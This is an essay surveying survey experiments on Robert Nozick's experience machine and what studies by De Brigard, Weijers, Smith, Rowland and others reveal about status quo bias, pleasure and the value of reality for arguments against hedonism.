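# Survey experiments on Nozick's experience machine

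## The experience machine and the argument the surveys test

The experience machine is an imaginary device that the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It would give its users any experiences they wanted, and while using it they would take those experiences for real life. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in, and he concluded that something besides pleasant experience matters to them. For decades many philosophers treated the case as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain in themselves make a life good or bad for the person living it. Since 2010 some philosophers have put the case and altered versions of it to students, members of the public and other philosophers. The answers changed with details that few people had thought relevant. Whether this damages Nozick's argument depends on which of several versions of the argument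 is meant, and some are much weaker than others.

### Nozick's two versions

In "The Experience Machine", a short section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Inside, you would not know that you were in a tank. Nozick also ruled out some easy reasons to refuse. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside and look after them, and a few moments of distress beforehand could hardly outweigh a lifetime of bliss.

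Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, people want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thought no one could say whether someone long in the tank is brave, kind or witty, because such a person is "an indeterminate blob". Third, the machine limits its users to a world no deeper than one that human beings can build. He then imagined further machines to supply what this one lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wished to be, and a result machine would bring about in the world any result you would have brought about yourself. All of these machines disturbed him because they live people's lives for them. He suggested that perhaps people want to live their own lives in contact with reality. The 1974 passage ends by arguing that until we know what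 matters besides experience, and know that it does not apply to animals, we cannot claim that only animals' feelings limit what we may do to them.

The version in his 1989 book *The Examined Life* more clearly targets the idea that happiness is the only important thing in life. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. You can program the rest of your life all at once, with an optional random device to add some uncertainty, and you will not remember having entered. Nozick also clarified that he was asking whether plugging in for good would be the best life, or tie for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture or whether a limited time on the machine might be pleasant or even useful. He then gave an example without a machine. Few parents would want their child to have a very satisfying life based on deceptions the child never discovered, with friends who only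 pretended to admire the child's work and a spouse who was secretly unfaithful.

The difference between the two versions matters in a survey. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 scenario to first-year university students. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 9% of those who refused said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing. A hedonist could refuse for the same reason. The 1989 version removes that reason, so it gives a cleaner choice between a life in the machine and a life outside it.

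### What is good for a person

Hedonism here is a theory of well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers call this prudential value and distinguish it from moral value. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) gives the example of pleasure at another person's misfortune, which may make someone's life better for them even though it is morally reprehensible. Similarly, having children to look after may be an excellent reason to stay out of the machine, but it does not show that life in the machine would be worse for the person who plugs in. To rule out such reasons, Nozick let everyone else plug in as well.

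Hedonism is the best-known of the mental state theories, which hold that only how experiences feel from the inside matters in itself to well-being. A mental state theorist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes a life go better, but only because of the winner's experiences, so merely seeming to win would be just as good if it felt the same. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, points out that many older critics of hedonism argued only about which mental states are valuable. One example was Sigmund Freud, who in his last illness preferred to think in pain rather than take drugs that dulled his mind. Someone who approves of Freud's choice can still believe that only experience counts. Nozick's machine can supply any experience, including clear thinking, so his objection, if it works, applies to every mental state theory.

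### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

The shortest version of the argument, one of several that Weijers and Nicholls (2018) list, is deductive: if hedonism were true, the vast majority of reasonable people would connect to the machine; they would not connect; so hedonism is false. The argument is valid, but its first premise is doubtful, because hedonism is a theory about what is good for people, not a prediction about what they will choose. People knowingly want things that do not benefit them. Hawkins says she would refuse the machine because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and she is fairly sure she would want to know this whether or not knowing was good for her. She also argues that separating self-interested refusals from the rest already requires a theory of well-being, which is what the argument is meant to help settle.

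Another deductive version infers that reality is valuable from the fact that most people value it. This does not follow. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, most people value wealth, but it is not a mistake to be indifferent to it. Silverstein traces the appeal of this version to the word "matters", which can describe what someone cares about, as in "it matters to me whether it rains today", or what a good life requires, as in "philosophy is all that matters in life". Nozick moves between saying that "we care about things" besides our feelings and discussing what "matters", so a reader can slide from caring to well-being without noticing the step.

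Silverstein considers the obvious premises that might fill the gap. One is that well-being consists in getting what you want, but most philosophers who use the machine against hedonism reject this, since people often get what they want and are no better off. Nozick rejected it explicitly, writing that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it". A more cautious premise treats desires as evidence of what is good for us, provided that nearly everyone has them and wants the thing for its own sake. Silverstein responds by imagining a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everybody craves them constantly, gets no enjoyment from smoking, and turns down a cure. These people want to smoke for its own sake and want nothing else, but it is hard to believe that smoking is the one thing that makes their lives go well.

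So what people want is at best fallible evidence of what is good for them. Fallible evidence is still evidence, though, and the stronger version of Nozick's argument asks for no more than that. It relies on inference to the best explanation, the principle that if a hypothesis best explains an observation, it is rational to believe the hypothesis. In the form that Weijers and Nicholls present, slightly shortened, it has four main steps:

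1. As far as experience goes, a life in the machine would be much better than a life in reality.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people, when asked to ignore their responsibilities to others, still say that they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to these people in itself.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to them in itself is that reality is good for them in itself.

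Hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for us in themselves, so it would then be rational to believe that hedonism is false. Weijers and Nicholls concede that a vast majority of reasonable people is an arbitrary standard, and that people can care about the wrong things. They reply that ethics has to rely on intuitions about value at some stage, and I see no way for either side to avoid that.

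Surveys can test some of these steps better than others. Step 1 is stipulated, but researchers can check whether respondents accept it, and some don't believe the machine would work. Step 2 is a claim about what people report, so a questionnaire tests it directly. Step 3 is about why people answer as they do, which researchers can investigate by varying the scenario. They keep the choice between pleasure and reality but change a detail that shouldn't matter to someone weighing the two. If the answers then change a lot, something other than the value of reality produced at least part of the original preference. No survey can test step 4. Everyone in Silverstein's tobacco world wants to smoke, but a poll there would not show whether smoking was good for anyone.

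However, step 4 depends on step 3. If people refuse the machine for reasons unconnected with reality, there is no concern for reality to explain, and the argument fails. That would remove one objection to hedonism, but it would not show that hedonism is true.

### Doubts about moving from preference to value

Philosophers had rival explanations for why people refuse the machine well before anyone ran a survey. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being*, asks readers to imagine being offered an extremely happy and productive life, which would also make other people happier, if they leave home, family and friends forever. He thinks most people would refuse this too. Everything in the new life would be real, so a preference for reality cannot explain their refusal. The same reluctance to leave their current lives may contribute to their refusal of the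 machine.

In his own explanation, Silverstein grants that people care about reality for its own sake and traces where that concern comes from. He borrows a theory from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, on which desires strengthen when acting on them brings happiness and fade when it brings misery. Someone may take up philosophy because it is enjoyable and end up wanting to do it for its own sake. Silverstein combines this with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who pursue only their own happiness tend not to find it. He concludes that people learn from experience to want things other than happiness, and to want them more. Because deception usually ends in suffering, they learn to want contact with reality. The machine is one of the very few cases where that desire leads away from happiness, but people still recoil from it because their desires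 formed in a world where losing touch with reality hurts. On this account, step 3 may be true, but step 4 is no longer the best explanation of it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that human motivation aims exclusively at pleasure. The refusals to plug in look like a counterexample to that theory, and its defenders have to appeal to unconscious desires for which they have no proof. This reply overstates Silverstein's position. He says plainly that people want things other than happiness for their own sake, and he adds in a note that happiness need not be the only source of their desires, so long as it is a large part of the story. But he does need a disputed theory of motivation. If happiness shapes many desires, it may well have shaped the desire for reality, but that modest claim doesn't support his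 bolder conclusion that all our desires point towards happiness and that hedonism best explains why they do.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, raises different objections to Silverstein's explanation. Even if past happiness gave people a strong desire for contact with reality, Silverstein would still have to explain how wanting something makes a person feel that it is good for people in general. He would also have to say which intuitions about well-being his explanation does not undermine, since a hedonist needs some of them, including the intuition that happiness is good. Bramble offers himself as a difficult case for this explanation, because he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for a person but doubts that he desires contact with reality for its own sake.

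Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's doubts are less tied to one theory of desire. In *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, published under the name Sharon Hewitt, Rawlette (2010) argues that stipulating something does not always change people's intuitions. Nozick can tell readers to disregard a practical worry, but it may still shape their reaction. She proposes filling in the concrete details that would make the worry irrelevant, after which the machine may start to look less bad. She also argues that hedonism could itself justify treating things besides pleasure as valuable in themselves, because people who do so may end up with more pleasure in the actual world. A hedonist should therefore expect to find people with apparently anti-hedonist intuitions, so finding them is not straightforward evidence against hedonism.

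### Why philosophers turned to surveys

Bramble thinks Nozick's objection never depended on what people would choose. On his reading, Nozick asks about the choice only to prompt a further intuition, that plugging in would not be best for someone, and this intuition conflicts with hedonism. Nozick could then admit that fear or habit explains many refusals and keep his objection. The philosopher Fred Feldman, whom Bramble cites as the chief dissenter, finds no such argument in the 1974 text, which is almost entirely about what people want and what matters to them. The 1989 text fits Bramble's reading much better. Yet even on that reading, Nozick doesn't argue for the intuition but relies on his readers to share it, and whether they do, and what prompts it, are again questions about people.

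Nozick wrote that we learn something by "realizing that we would not use it", but he had not surveyed people to check. His argument depends on this claim, and Weijers lists twenty-eight authors who stated or implied that the case is a knockdown refutation of hedonism or of mental state theories generally. As late as 2016 Hawkins wrote that she knew of no rigorous test of the original scenario, and that the anecdotes of philosophers who had taught it were mixed. Meanwhile the rival explanations had become more specific. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, names risk aversion and status quo bias (an irrational preference for things to stay as they are), and psychologists already had ways of testing for both. Nozick's basic prediction was right, since large majorities do refuse the original scenario. In Weijers's test 84% refused, as did 71% when Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's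 experience machine*, used a shorter version.

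## Status quo bias and attachment to one's present life

Everyone who answers Nozick's question believes they already live in reality. Choosing reality therefore also means keeping their current life, so a survey using the original scenario cannot show which of the two they want.

Status quo bias alone could lead people to choose reality. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, reviews the psychological evidence for it. People tend to value a possible gain only about half as much as they value avoiding the loss of something equivalent they already have. In one experiment, researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them swap. If owning the item made no difference, about half should have wanted to swap, but only about 10% did. In another study, researchers offered electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability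 and labelled one as their current service. Among customers with expensive, reliable power, 60% preferred what they had, as did 58% of those with cheaper, less reliable power. Only 6% of each group preferred the other group's service. Weijers grants that both results could have other explanations, but psychologists generally accept that the bias is real and widespread.

### Reversing the choice

In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed a way to separate the wish for reality from the wish to keep one's present life. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, readers of his version imagine that they are already connected to an experience machine and decide whether to get off, even though they would lose significant pleasure. The choice is still between pleasure and reality, but staying in the machine now preserves their present life. If people reject Nozick's machine because they value contact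 with reality, most should want to leave Kolber's. If most want to stay, the better explanation for rejecting Nozick's machine is that people dislike giving up the life they know.

Weijers wrote a reversed scenario of his own, the Trip to Reality. In it, you learn at a conference on the experience machine that you are in one, and you take a pill that wakes you up. Reality is much like the world you knew but slightly duller. Most of your friends and family are in machines or never existed, and your real father is not the man you know as Dad. A second pill would return you to your old life with no memory of leaving. Weijers says that far more people choose the machine in this scenario than in Nozick's, but he bases this on his experience presenting the two cases and on another philosopher's data.

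Weijers also admits that the reversal changes how risky the machine seems. Computers crash, so an unfamiliar machine may seem dangerous even when the scenario guarantees that it works, while one that has already run your whole life without a fault seems safe. He counts this difference as part of status quo bias, but a person who refuses Nozick's machine for fear of a breakdown may not be attached to their present life.

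### De Brigard's students

The data came from Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student, who published *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* in 2010. Ross (2022) quotes his scenario in *A Response to The Experience Machine*. In it, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning and explains that neurophysiologists have plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake. Everything you have lived through came from a program designed to give you pleasure, including the unpleasant moments, which were meant to prepare you for greater pleasures. You can stay connected and he will erase your memory of the conversation, or you can go back to your real life.

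De Brigard gave this scenario to 72 undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, 24 for each of three versions. The neutral version did not describe real life. In the second, you are really a prisoner in a maximum-security jail in West Virginia, and in the third you are really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality in the neutral version, 13% when it meant prison and 50% when it meant Monaco.

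People who cared only about contact with reality would leave in every version, but 87% of the students would not leave for a prison cell. People who cared only about pleasure would also avoid the prison, but they would presumably take the millionaire's life in Monaco. Surprisingly, half the students turned it down. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they already have, even if it "may be completely virtual".

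But his own text allows another explanation. The visitor says that the program exists to provide pleasure, so a pleasure-seeker might reasonably expect to be happier in the machine than in Monaco. The visitor also offers to erase the memory of the conversation only for those who stay, so a student could easily assume that those who left would remember everyone in their old life and grieve for them.

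Status quo bias also does not explain the neutral version by itself. If the students had only wanted to keep the life they had, a large majority should have chosen to stay, but slightly more than half chose a real life they knew nothing about. De Brigard suspected that some of them had imagined a real life much like their current one. In a follow-up he added that life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far", and 59% then chose to stay, compared with 46% before. The change is in the direction he predicted, but the first group had only 24 people, so the 13-point difference could easily be due to chance.

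Groups of this size give only rough estimates. When 12 of 24 people choose to stay, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 69%. The experiment shows that the prison put people off leaving, but not that Monaco and the undescribed life were equally attractive, because a real difference of 20 points between them could have gone undetected.

De Brigard also never gave his students Nozick's scenario, so his data cannot show how far the reversal moved them. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers compares results across studies instead: 66 of his 79 students chose reality in Nozick's scenario, against 3 of the 24 in De Brigard's prison version. He warns that differences between the two groups may account for some of the gap. The prison version also inflates it, because the prospect of a prison cell gives people a strong reason, unrelated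 to familiarity, to stay connected. In the neutral version, 54% chose reality, which is still a large drop from 84%.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard again uses the reversed scenario to argue that cognitive biases shape these preferences, and draws a parallel with Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. The parallel is loose because, unlike users of Nozick's machine, people in Second Life know that they are using a computer and meet other real people there.

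### Weijers's sequence of scenarios

Following Weijers, Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard's reversal replaced a bias towards reality with one towards the machine. De Brigard's results may show that the starting point matters without showing what people would choose if neither life were already theirs.

Weijers tried to build a scenario with no such starting point. In August 2012 he handed out surveys in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student saw only one of seven scenarios, so the results compare different groups and do not record anyone changing their mind. Philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly. Four of the scenarios form a sequence:

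- **Nozick's original scenario.** This is the baseline, in which 84% chose reality.
- **Self.** The choice still concerns your own life, but Weijers rewrote the case to remove irrelevant reasons for refusing. You have tried a machine before. Inside, it felt as though you were making decisions and facing tough situations, and your experiences were far more enjoyable and varied.
- **Stranger.** Someone called Boris has received the offer, and you judge what would be best for him. You have no life of your own to lose.
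- **No Status Quo.** Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one life for good, he will not remember choosing, and either life will be very different from yours.

In the last scenario, 42 of 77 students (54.5%) said that Boris should choose the machine. Only 16% had chosen it for themselves in Nozick's version. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the 95% confidence interval for the 54.5% figure runs from about 43% to 65%, so the result is not clear evidence of a majority for the machine.

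It is harder to say how much each step contributed. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), the slides for a later talk, reports increases of 16 points from Nozick's scenario to Self, 12 from Self to Stranger and 12 from Stranger to No Status Quo. The steps look less equal in the earlier article, where their p-values appear to be 0.008, 0.015 and 0.457. The last value means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large nearly half the time. If these values are right, most of the change in 2012 came from tidying the scenario and asking about someone else, and balancing the two starting points added little. An earlier run in 2011, with slightly different wording, gave more support to that last step. In that run, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for Boris in the No Status Quo version, compared with 45 of 93 in the Stranger version. The difference was 12 points,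 with a p-value of 0.051, though this came from a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the difference in advance.

Asking about Boris removes the respondent's attachment to their own life, but students may also recommend the machine partly because they know almost nothing about him except how enjoyable his two lives have been. The scenario names no friends or projects for them to weigh against pleasure. The No Status Quo version would strengthen this effect by adding that nearly all his best experiences were in the machine. Rowland suggests instead that students may value reality in itself but still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it.

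Weijers concluded that philosophers who use an experience machine to assess mental state theories should use this scenario, but that it gives no strong evidence for or against those theories.

### Smith's alternative: people have something to lose

Basil Smith's *Can we test the experience machine?* (2011) accepts that people resist leaving their current lives but denies that this is irrational. In De Brigard's scenario, leaving the machine means losing every relationship you have and starting again somewhere unfamiliar, and Smith argues that people may reasonably want to avoid these losses. On this view, the students who turned down Monaco were protecting their friendships and homes, and the wealth they were offered there was not enough to compensate.

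Smith tested the idea with two reversed scenarios in which real life would be as pleasant as life in the machine. In one, people returning to reality would have to build new relationships and get used to a new place, and 71% of respondents chose to stay in the machine. In the other, someone would recreate the people and surroundings they knew, so that life would go on exactly as before. Weijers objects to this second scenario because people give up nothing by choosing reality if their experience stays the same. He accepts that Smith's experiments reveal a real imbalance in De Brigard's scenarios, which may make status quo bias look significantly stronger than it is, but he thinks a non-negligible bias would remain.

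Smith also doubted that surveys could settle the matter. He criticised De Brigard's small samples, reliance on students and lack of detail about his procedure. Smith's own respondents came from two countries and a wider range of backgrounds. Weijers replies that Smith's 71% is fairly close to the 59% that De Brigard found among students when he stressed how different life outside would be, and that Smith's extra emphasis on starting again might explain most of the gap. This is some evidence that students are not unusual, but it is weak because it rests on a single comparison between differently worded scenarios. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better reply, which is that these experiments challenge how philosophers have used a supposedly common intuition, and such a challenge does not require a representative sample of humanity. But Nozick's argument appeals to what most reasonable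 people prefer, so if some large group answered consistently across all the scenarios, a defender could rebuild the argument on that group.

Smith's most general objection was that people filling in a questionnaire cannot put themselves in the state of mind of someone really facing such a choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, since people may judge more rationally when they are not feeling strong emotion. The objection also applies equally to Nozick, who asked his readers to imagine the choice and drew conclusions from their answers.

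### When family and friends have already plugged in

By 2018 Weijers was taking Smith's explanation more seriously. He suggested that perhaps most or all of the apparent status quo effect came from people wanting to keep their existing relationships, and noted that Nozick never made clear whether a user could keep experiencing them inside the machine. Weijers therefore ran a new survey of US respondents who had at least finished high school, using Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

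The first version offered a permanent place in a single-person machine, where users would meet no real people but would experience enhanced versions of all their favourite people. Of 140 respondents, 42% said that accepting would be best for themselves. In the second version, all the respondent's family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and the respondent would have no further contact with them either way. Of 101 respondents, 68% would then accept, a difference of 26 points (p < 0.0001).

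One detail about other people thus turned a minority for the machine into a clear majority. Because the share who stayed out fell from 58% to 32%, Weijers said that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. Those percentages show how many people stayed out, though, not how much any of them values reality. The added detail may also have made the machine seem safe and pleasant, since everyone the respondents loved had chosen it. It also meant that nobody would be left behind to miss them, which may have mattered to respondents even though both versions told them to ignore the effects on others.

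Weijers also looked for personal characteristics that predicted the answers. In the first version, people were more likely to accept if they were more interested in virtual reality, had recently felt more depressed or scored higher on a measure of closed-mindedness. Neither interest in virtual reality nor depression predicted the answers in the second version. There, people who described their relationships as supportive and rewarding were more likely to enter the machine, perhaps because it was the only place left where they could seem to continue those relationships. Weijers called this part of the work "fishing" because he had tested many variables without correcting for their number. Some will look significant by chance, so these results need testing in future studies before they can be treated as established.

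### Bias or value?

If people stay out of the machine because they are attached to the life they have, it still matters whether that attachment is a mistake. Weijers's standard for an irrational attachment comes close to assuming hedonism. In *Intuitive Biases* he gives the example of a child's first pair of shoes, which have no resale value but bring the parent joy. He says it would be irrational for the parent to prefer the shoes to something that would bring more joy, if everything else were equal. He likewise considers it irrational to prefer real relatives to simulated ones when the simulated ones would give the same or a better experience. But someone who thinks that real relationships are good in themselves has no reason to accept this standard, and the machine was meant to help answer whether anything besides experience is good in itself. The students with the mugs are a much clearer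 case of bias, because they had been given the mugs at random a short time before and it is hard to see what they could have come to value in them.

In his second reply, Weijers welcomes the conclusion that it is rational to return to the machine in the Trip to Reality because your relationships are there, since this would mean that a life that is not real can be rationally preferable to one that is. That counts against the claim that reality always comes first, but it does not yet support hedonism. People who return because they would be miserable otherwise are choosing as a hedonist would, but those who would turn down a happier life to stay with a simulated family want something other than pleasure. A broader mental state theory could count the continuing experience of particular relationships as good in itself, but hedonism cannot.

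In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) allowed that whether the preference is a bias may depend on whether relationships must continue in reality or only in experience. He imagined that every other human being has gone and that you can either stay in your familiar surroundings or enter an equally pleasant machine that continues your relationships. He expected people to choose the machine, and concluded that reality matters less to them than other people do. However, he had no survey of this case, and his 2018 results suggest that the contrast between reality and people is too simple. In the first version of the 2018 survey, the machine offered far more pleasure and enhanced copies of the respondent's favourite people, yet most respondents stayed out. Many of them probably would have accepted if their family and friends had already gone. They seem to have wanted the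 company of particular real people, beyond the pleasure and the copies, and such company is one form of contact with reality.

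## Separating the value of reality from the value of pleasure

Anyone who accepts Nozick's offer both gains pleasure and loses contact with reality, so a refusal doesn't show how much the person values either one. Researchers have tried two ways of separating them. One is to offer the pleasure without taking people out of the real world. The other is to make life inside and outside the machine equally pleasant, so that the two differ only in whether they are real.

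### Pills instead of a machine

Hindriks and Douven tried the first way by offering people an experience pill as well as their short version of the machine. In the wording quoted by Buscicchi (2021) in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, you would take the pill every day for the rest of your life, it would do no long-term damage to your health, and your experiences would be "almost exclusively pleasurable". Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. A third scenario offered a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, which 89% would take, according to Deena Mousa's March 2024 article for BBC Future.

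Someone who takes the experience pill keeps their real job, home and friends but feels differently about them. The functioning pill is even less intrusive, because it presumably helps people to do things themselves. Hindriks and Douven took these results to support Nozick, because people were more willing to accept an offer when it interfered less with their contact with the world.

Buscicchi objects that the choice to take the pill differs from the choice to enter the machine, because the pill changes what people feel but not what they perceive. He compares it to cocaine or amphetamines rather than LSD. He thinks people offered the pill weigh pleasure against having feelings that suit the situation, such as grief at a friend's funeral. The equivalent choice with machines would be between two virtual lives with the same storyline, one with extra pleasure and one with fitting emotions.

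He is right about the 47% who refused the pill. A wish to stay in the real world does not explain their answer, because they would have stayed there either way. Some of those who refused the machine may have had the same reason as those who refused the pill, since the machine also offers almost unbroken pleasure. This does not help hedonists, who have as much trouble explaining why people would give up harmless pleasure to have fitting emotions. Only the 24-point gap between machine and pill could reflect the value people place on contact with reality, and even that has other possible causes. Pills are more familiar than experience machines, and people who take one keep the life they have. Since 89% would take a pill to function better, a general dislike of pills probably does not explain the refusals. That result does not count against hedonism, though, because a hedonist would also expect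 to be happier when functioning better.

### When both lives are equally pleasant

Rowland, who now publishes as Cosker-Rowland, tried the second way, because the students who chose the machine for Boris in Weijers's No Status Quo scenario may have valued reality but valued the extra pleasure more. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. If some students held it, a majority choosing the machine doesn't necessarily show that most of them were hedonists. Rowland illustrates the view with an extreme case. Suppose your real life is one of constant pain, alone and without achievement, and the machine is the only escape. You could choose the machine because that life is so bad, and still believe that reality is good for people.

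Rowland finds further support in De Brigard's results, since far more students refused to leave the machine for prison than for Monaco. This difference adds little support, because hedonists would also prefer Monaco to prison.

The idea of holding pleasure equal came from the philosophers Roger Crisp and Eden Lin. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), as Buscicchi relates, Crisp compared a rich life, which included writing a great novel and making scientific discoveries, with a life that felt exactly the same but was spent in a machine. Lin's *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016) describes Adam, who has a good, ordinary life in the real world, and Bill, whose life feels identical although a robot connected him to a machine just after his birth. Nobody knows that Bill exists. Lin asks whose life is better, not which one anybody would choose, and neither man has to leave a familiar life,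 so Lin argues that status quo bias cannot affect the answer. Because Adam and Bill have exactly the same pleasures and pains, hedonism is false if Adam's life is better for him than Bill's is for Bill.

Rowland surveyed 81 people on Mechanical Turk using a rewritten version of the story of Boris. In this version, half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine and half in reality. He would be equally happy and live equally long whichever life he chose, and the machine would not break down. If he chose neither life, he would die. Of the 81 respondents, 73 (90%; 95% confidence interval about 82% to 95%) said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine life would be safer or more pleasant.

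However, respondents had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a convinced hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a mistake that severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that respondents also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. Rowland adds that indifferent people should have ticked the two boxes about equally often. This is the most persuasive part of the reply, because only one vote for the machine remains once we set aside the seven votes with other explanations, so few people can have chosen at random. The written explanations are weaker evidence, because people often find reasons for a choice after making it.

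Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, criticises De Brigard's and Weijers's experiments for a limitation similar to the missing option in Rowland's survey. Respondents could not tick "don't know", or indicate how hard they found the choice or how sure they were of it. But Stevenson concedes a reviewer's point that people could have written in a third answer, and that Weijers's students had space to explain their indecision.

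Moral judgements may also influence the answers. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, discussing Crisp's pair of lives, argued that only the real life contributes something to the world. People may therefore rate it higher because it is morally better, even when the question is only about what is good for the person living it. Buscicchi illustrates this with Becky, a scientist about to find a cure for cancer, and a second Becky who has the same experiences in a machine. It is hard to compare them without thinking of the patients. He has the same concern about Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, who dies wrongly believing that his family loves him and his company is thriving. Readers who pity him may partly be condemning the people who deceived him.

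Lin thinks it unreasonable to explain the comparison of Adam and Bill in this way, and Adam certainly doesn't help others as much as Becky does. Still, Adam presumably helps some people, while Bill helps nobody. Rowland told respondents to ignore the effects on Boris's family, friends and society, but they may not have managed to. A better check would be to describe a real life that does nobody else any good and see whether people still prefer it.

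### The freebie problem

Even if Rowland's respondents thought only about what was good for Boris, they could choose reality without making him any less happy. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, argue that this makes the answers almost worthless as evidence. No reasonable person is completely certain that hedonism is true, so even a hedonist should allow some chance that reality is good in itself. It would then be foolish to turn reality down, because the real life is better if reality is good in itself and equally good if it isn't.

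Buscicchi compares this to a choice between a house and the same house with health insurance. Most people would take the insurance, but this shows only that they think it might have some value. To find out whether they value it much, you would have to offer them a choice between a big house without insurance and a medium-sized one with it.

The same kind of test would also seem to refute hedonism's rivals. Weijers and Nicholls apply it to the theory that only the satisfaction of desires makes a life go well. Even a firm believer in this theory should choose a very happy life over one that is miserable throughout but fulfills equally many desires, in case the theory is wrong. Buscicchi adds that theories listing several goods face the same problem, because one can always add another plausible good and the longer list will look better. If every theory fails this kind of test, failing it is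 not a reason to reject hedonism in particular.

But the freebie problem shows only that a hedonist could sensibly choose reality, not that Rowland's respondents were reasoning like cautious hedonists. Buscicchi says explicitly that he is not trying to explain why 90% of them chose as they did. The argument from the machine relies on the best explanation of people's preferences, so a good reason for choosing reality counts as a rival explanation only if it actually influenced their choice. Most of the respondents wrote that reality matters in itself, which would be an odd reason to give if they were only guarding against a small chance that it does.

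Lin can also reply that judging Adam's life to be better is different from choosing it in case it is better. People will accept a free lottery ticket without believing that it will win. Weijers and Nicholls treat choosing a life and judging it better as "effectively equivalent in most cases", but someone who is hedging can choose a life without judging it better. Hedging is a bigger problem for Rowland's survey than for Lin's argument, because the survey asked what the best thing for Boris to do would be.

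### What each kind of choice can reveal

A simple calculation, offered purely as an illustration, makes the difference between the two kinds of test clearer. Suppose that the value of a life for the person living it is

value = pleasure + w × reality

where reality is 1 for a real life and 0 for a life in the machine, and w is the weight that reality has. For a hedonist, w is zero. In an equal-pleasure test, both lives contain 7 units of pleasure. In a trade-off test, the real life contains 6 and the machine life 9. The table shows what four imaginary people would choose. The second is 95% confident that w is 0 but thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 2, so for this person the expected value of w is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

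| Person | w | Equal pleasure: reality v. machine | Trade-off: reality v. machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced hedonist | 0 | 7 v. 7, no preference | 6 v. 9, machine |
| Cautious hedonist | 0.1 (expected) | 7.1 v. 7, reality | 6.1 v. 9, machine |
| Gives reality some weight | 2 | 9 v. 7, reality | 8 v. 9, machine |
| Gives reality great weight | 5 | 12 v. 7, reality | 11 v. 9, reality |

The equal-pleasure test shows whether w is above zero but not how large it is, and even a small credence that w is positive is enough to make someone choose reality. The trade-off test shows whether w is large enough to outweigh 3 units of pleasure, but choosing the machine does not show that w is zero. Neither test distinguishes the cautious hedonist from the person who gives reality some weight. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the amount of pleasure at stake. If the machine offered just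 1 extra unit, only the cautious hedonist would still choose it.

Rowland's 90% for reality and Weijers's 55% for the machine are compatible if most people give reality some weight, but about half of them think the extra pleasure in Weijers's scenario outweighs it. Stevenson explains the conflicting results in a similar way. He treats people's answers as calculations of what a person would gain and give up, not direct intuitions about what is good in itself. People with the same values can therefore give different answers when the gains and losses change.

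This is plausible, though with freely chosen weights it could fit almost any set of percentages. It also doesn't explain why Weijers's students were more willing to choose the machine for a stranger than for themselves, even though the pleasure on offer was much the same.

Weijers and Nicholls want to go back to trade-offs but let people give equal ratings. They propose describing two people whose lives were very different from the respondent's. One spent his whole life in a machine and had very positive experiences, and the other lived in reality and had slightly positive ones. Respondents would rate each life from 1 to 10 on how good it was for the person living it. Weijers and Nicholls say it would be reasonable to believe hedonism is false unless the vast majority of acceptable answers favoured the machine life.

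That is a hard test for hedonism to pass. In the No Status Quo scenario, about 45% of students still chose reality for Boris. A similar split in the new survey would count against hedonism by this standard, unless many of those who chose reality had misunderstood the scenario or refused to accept it.

### Choosing for someone who will never know

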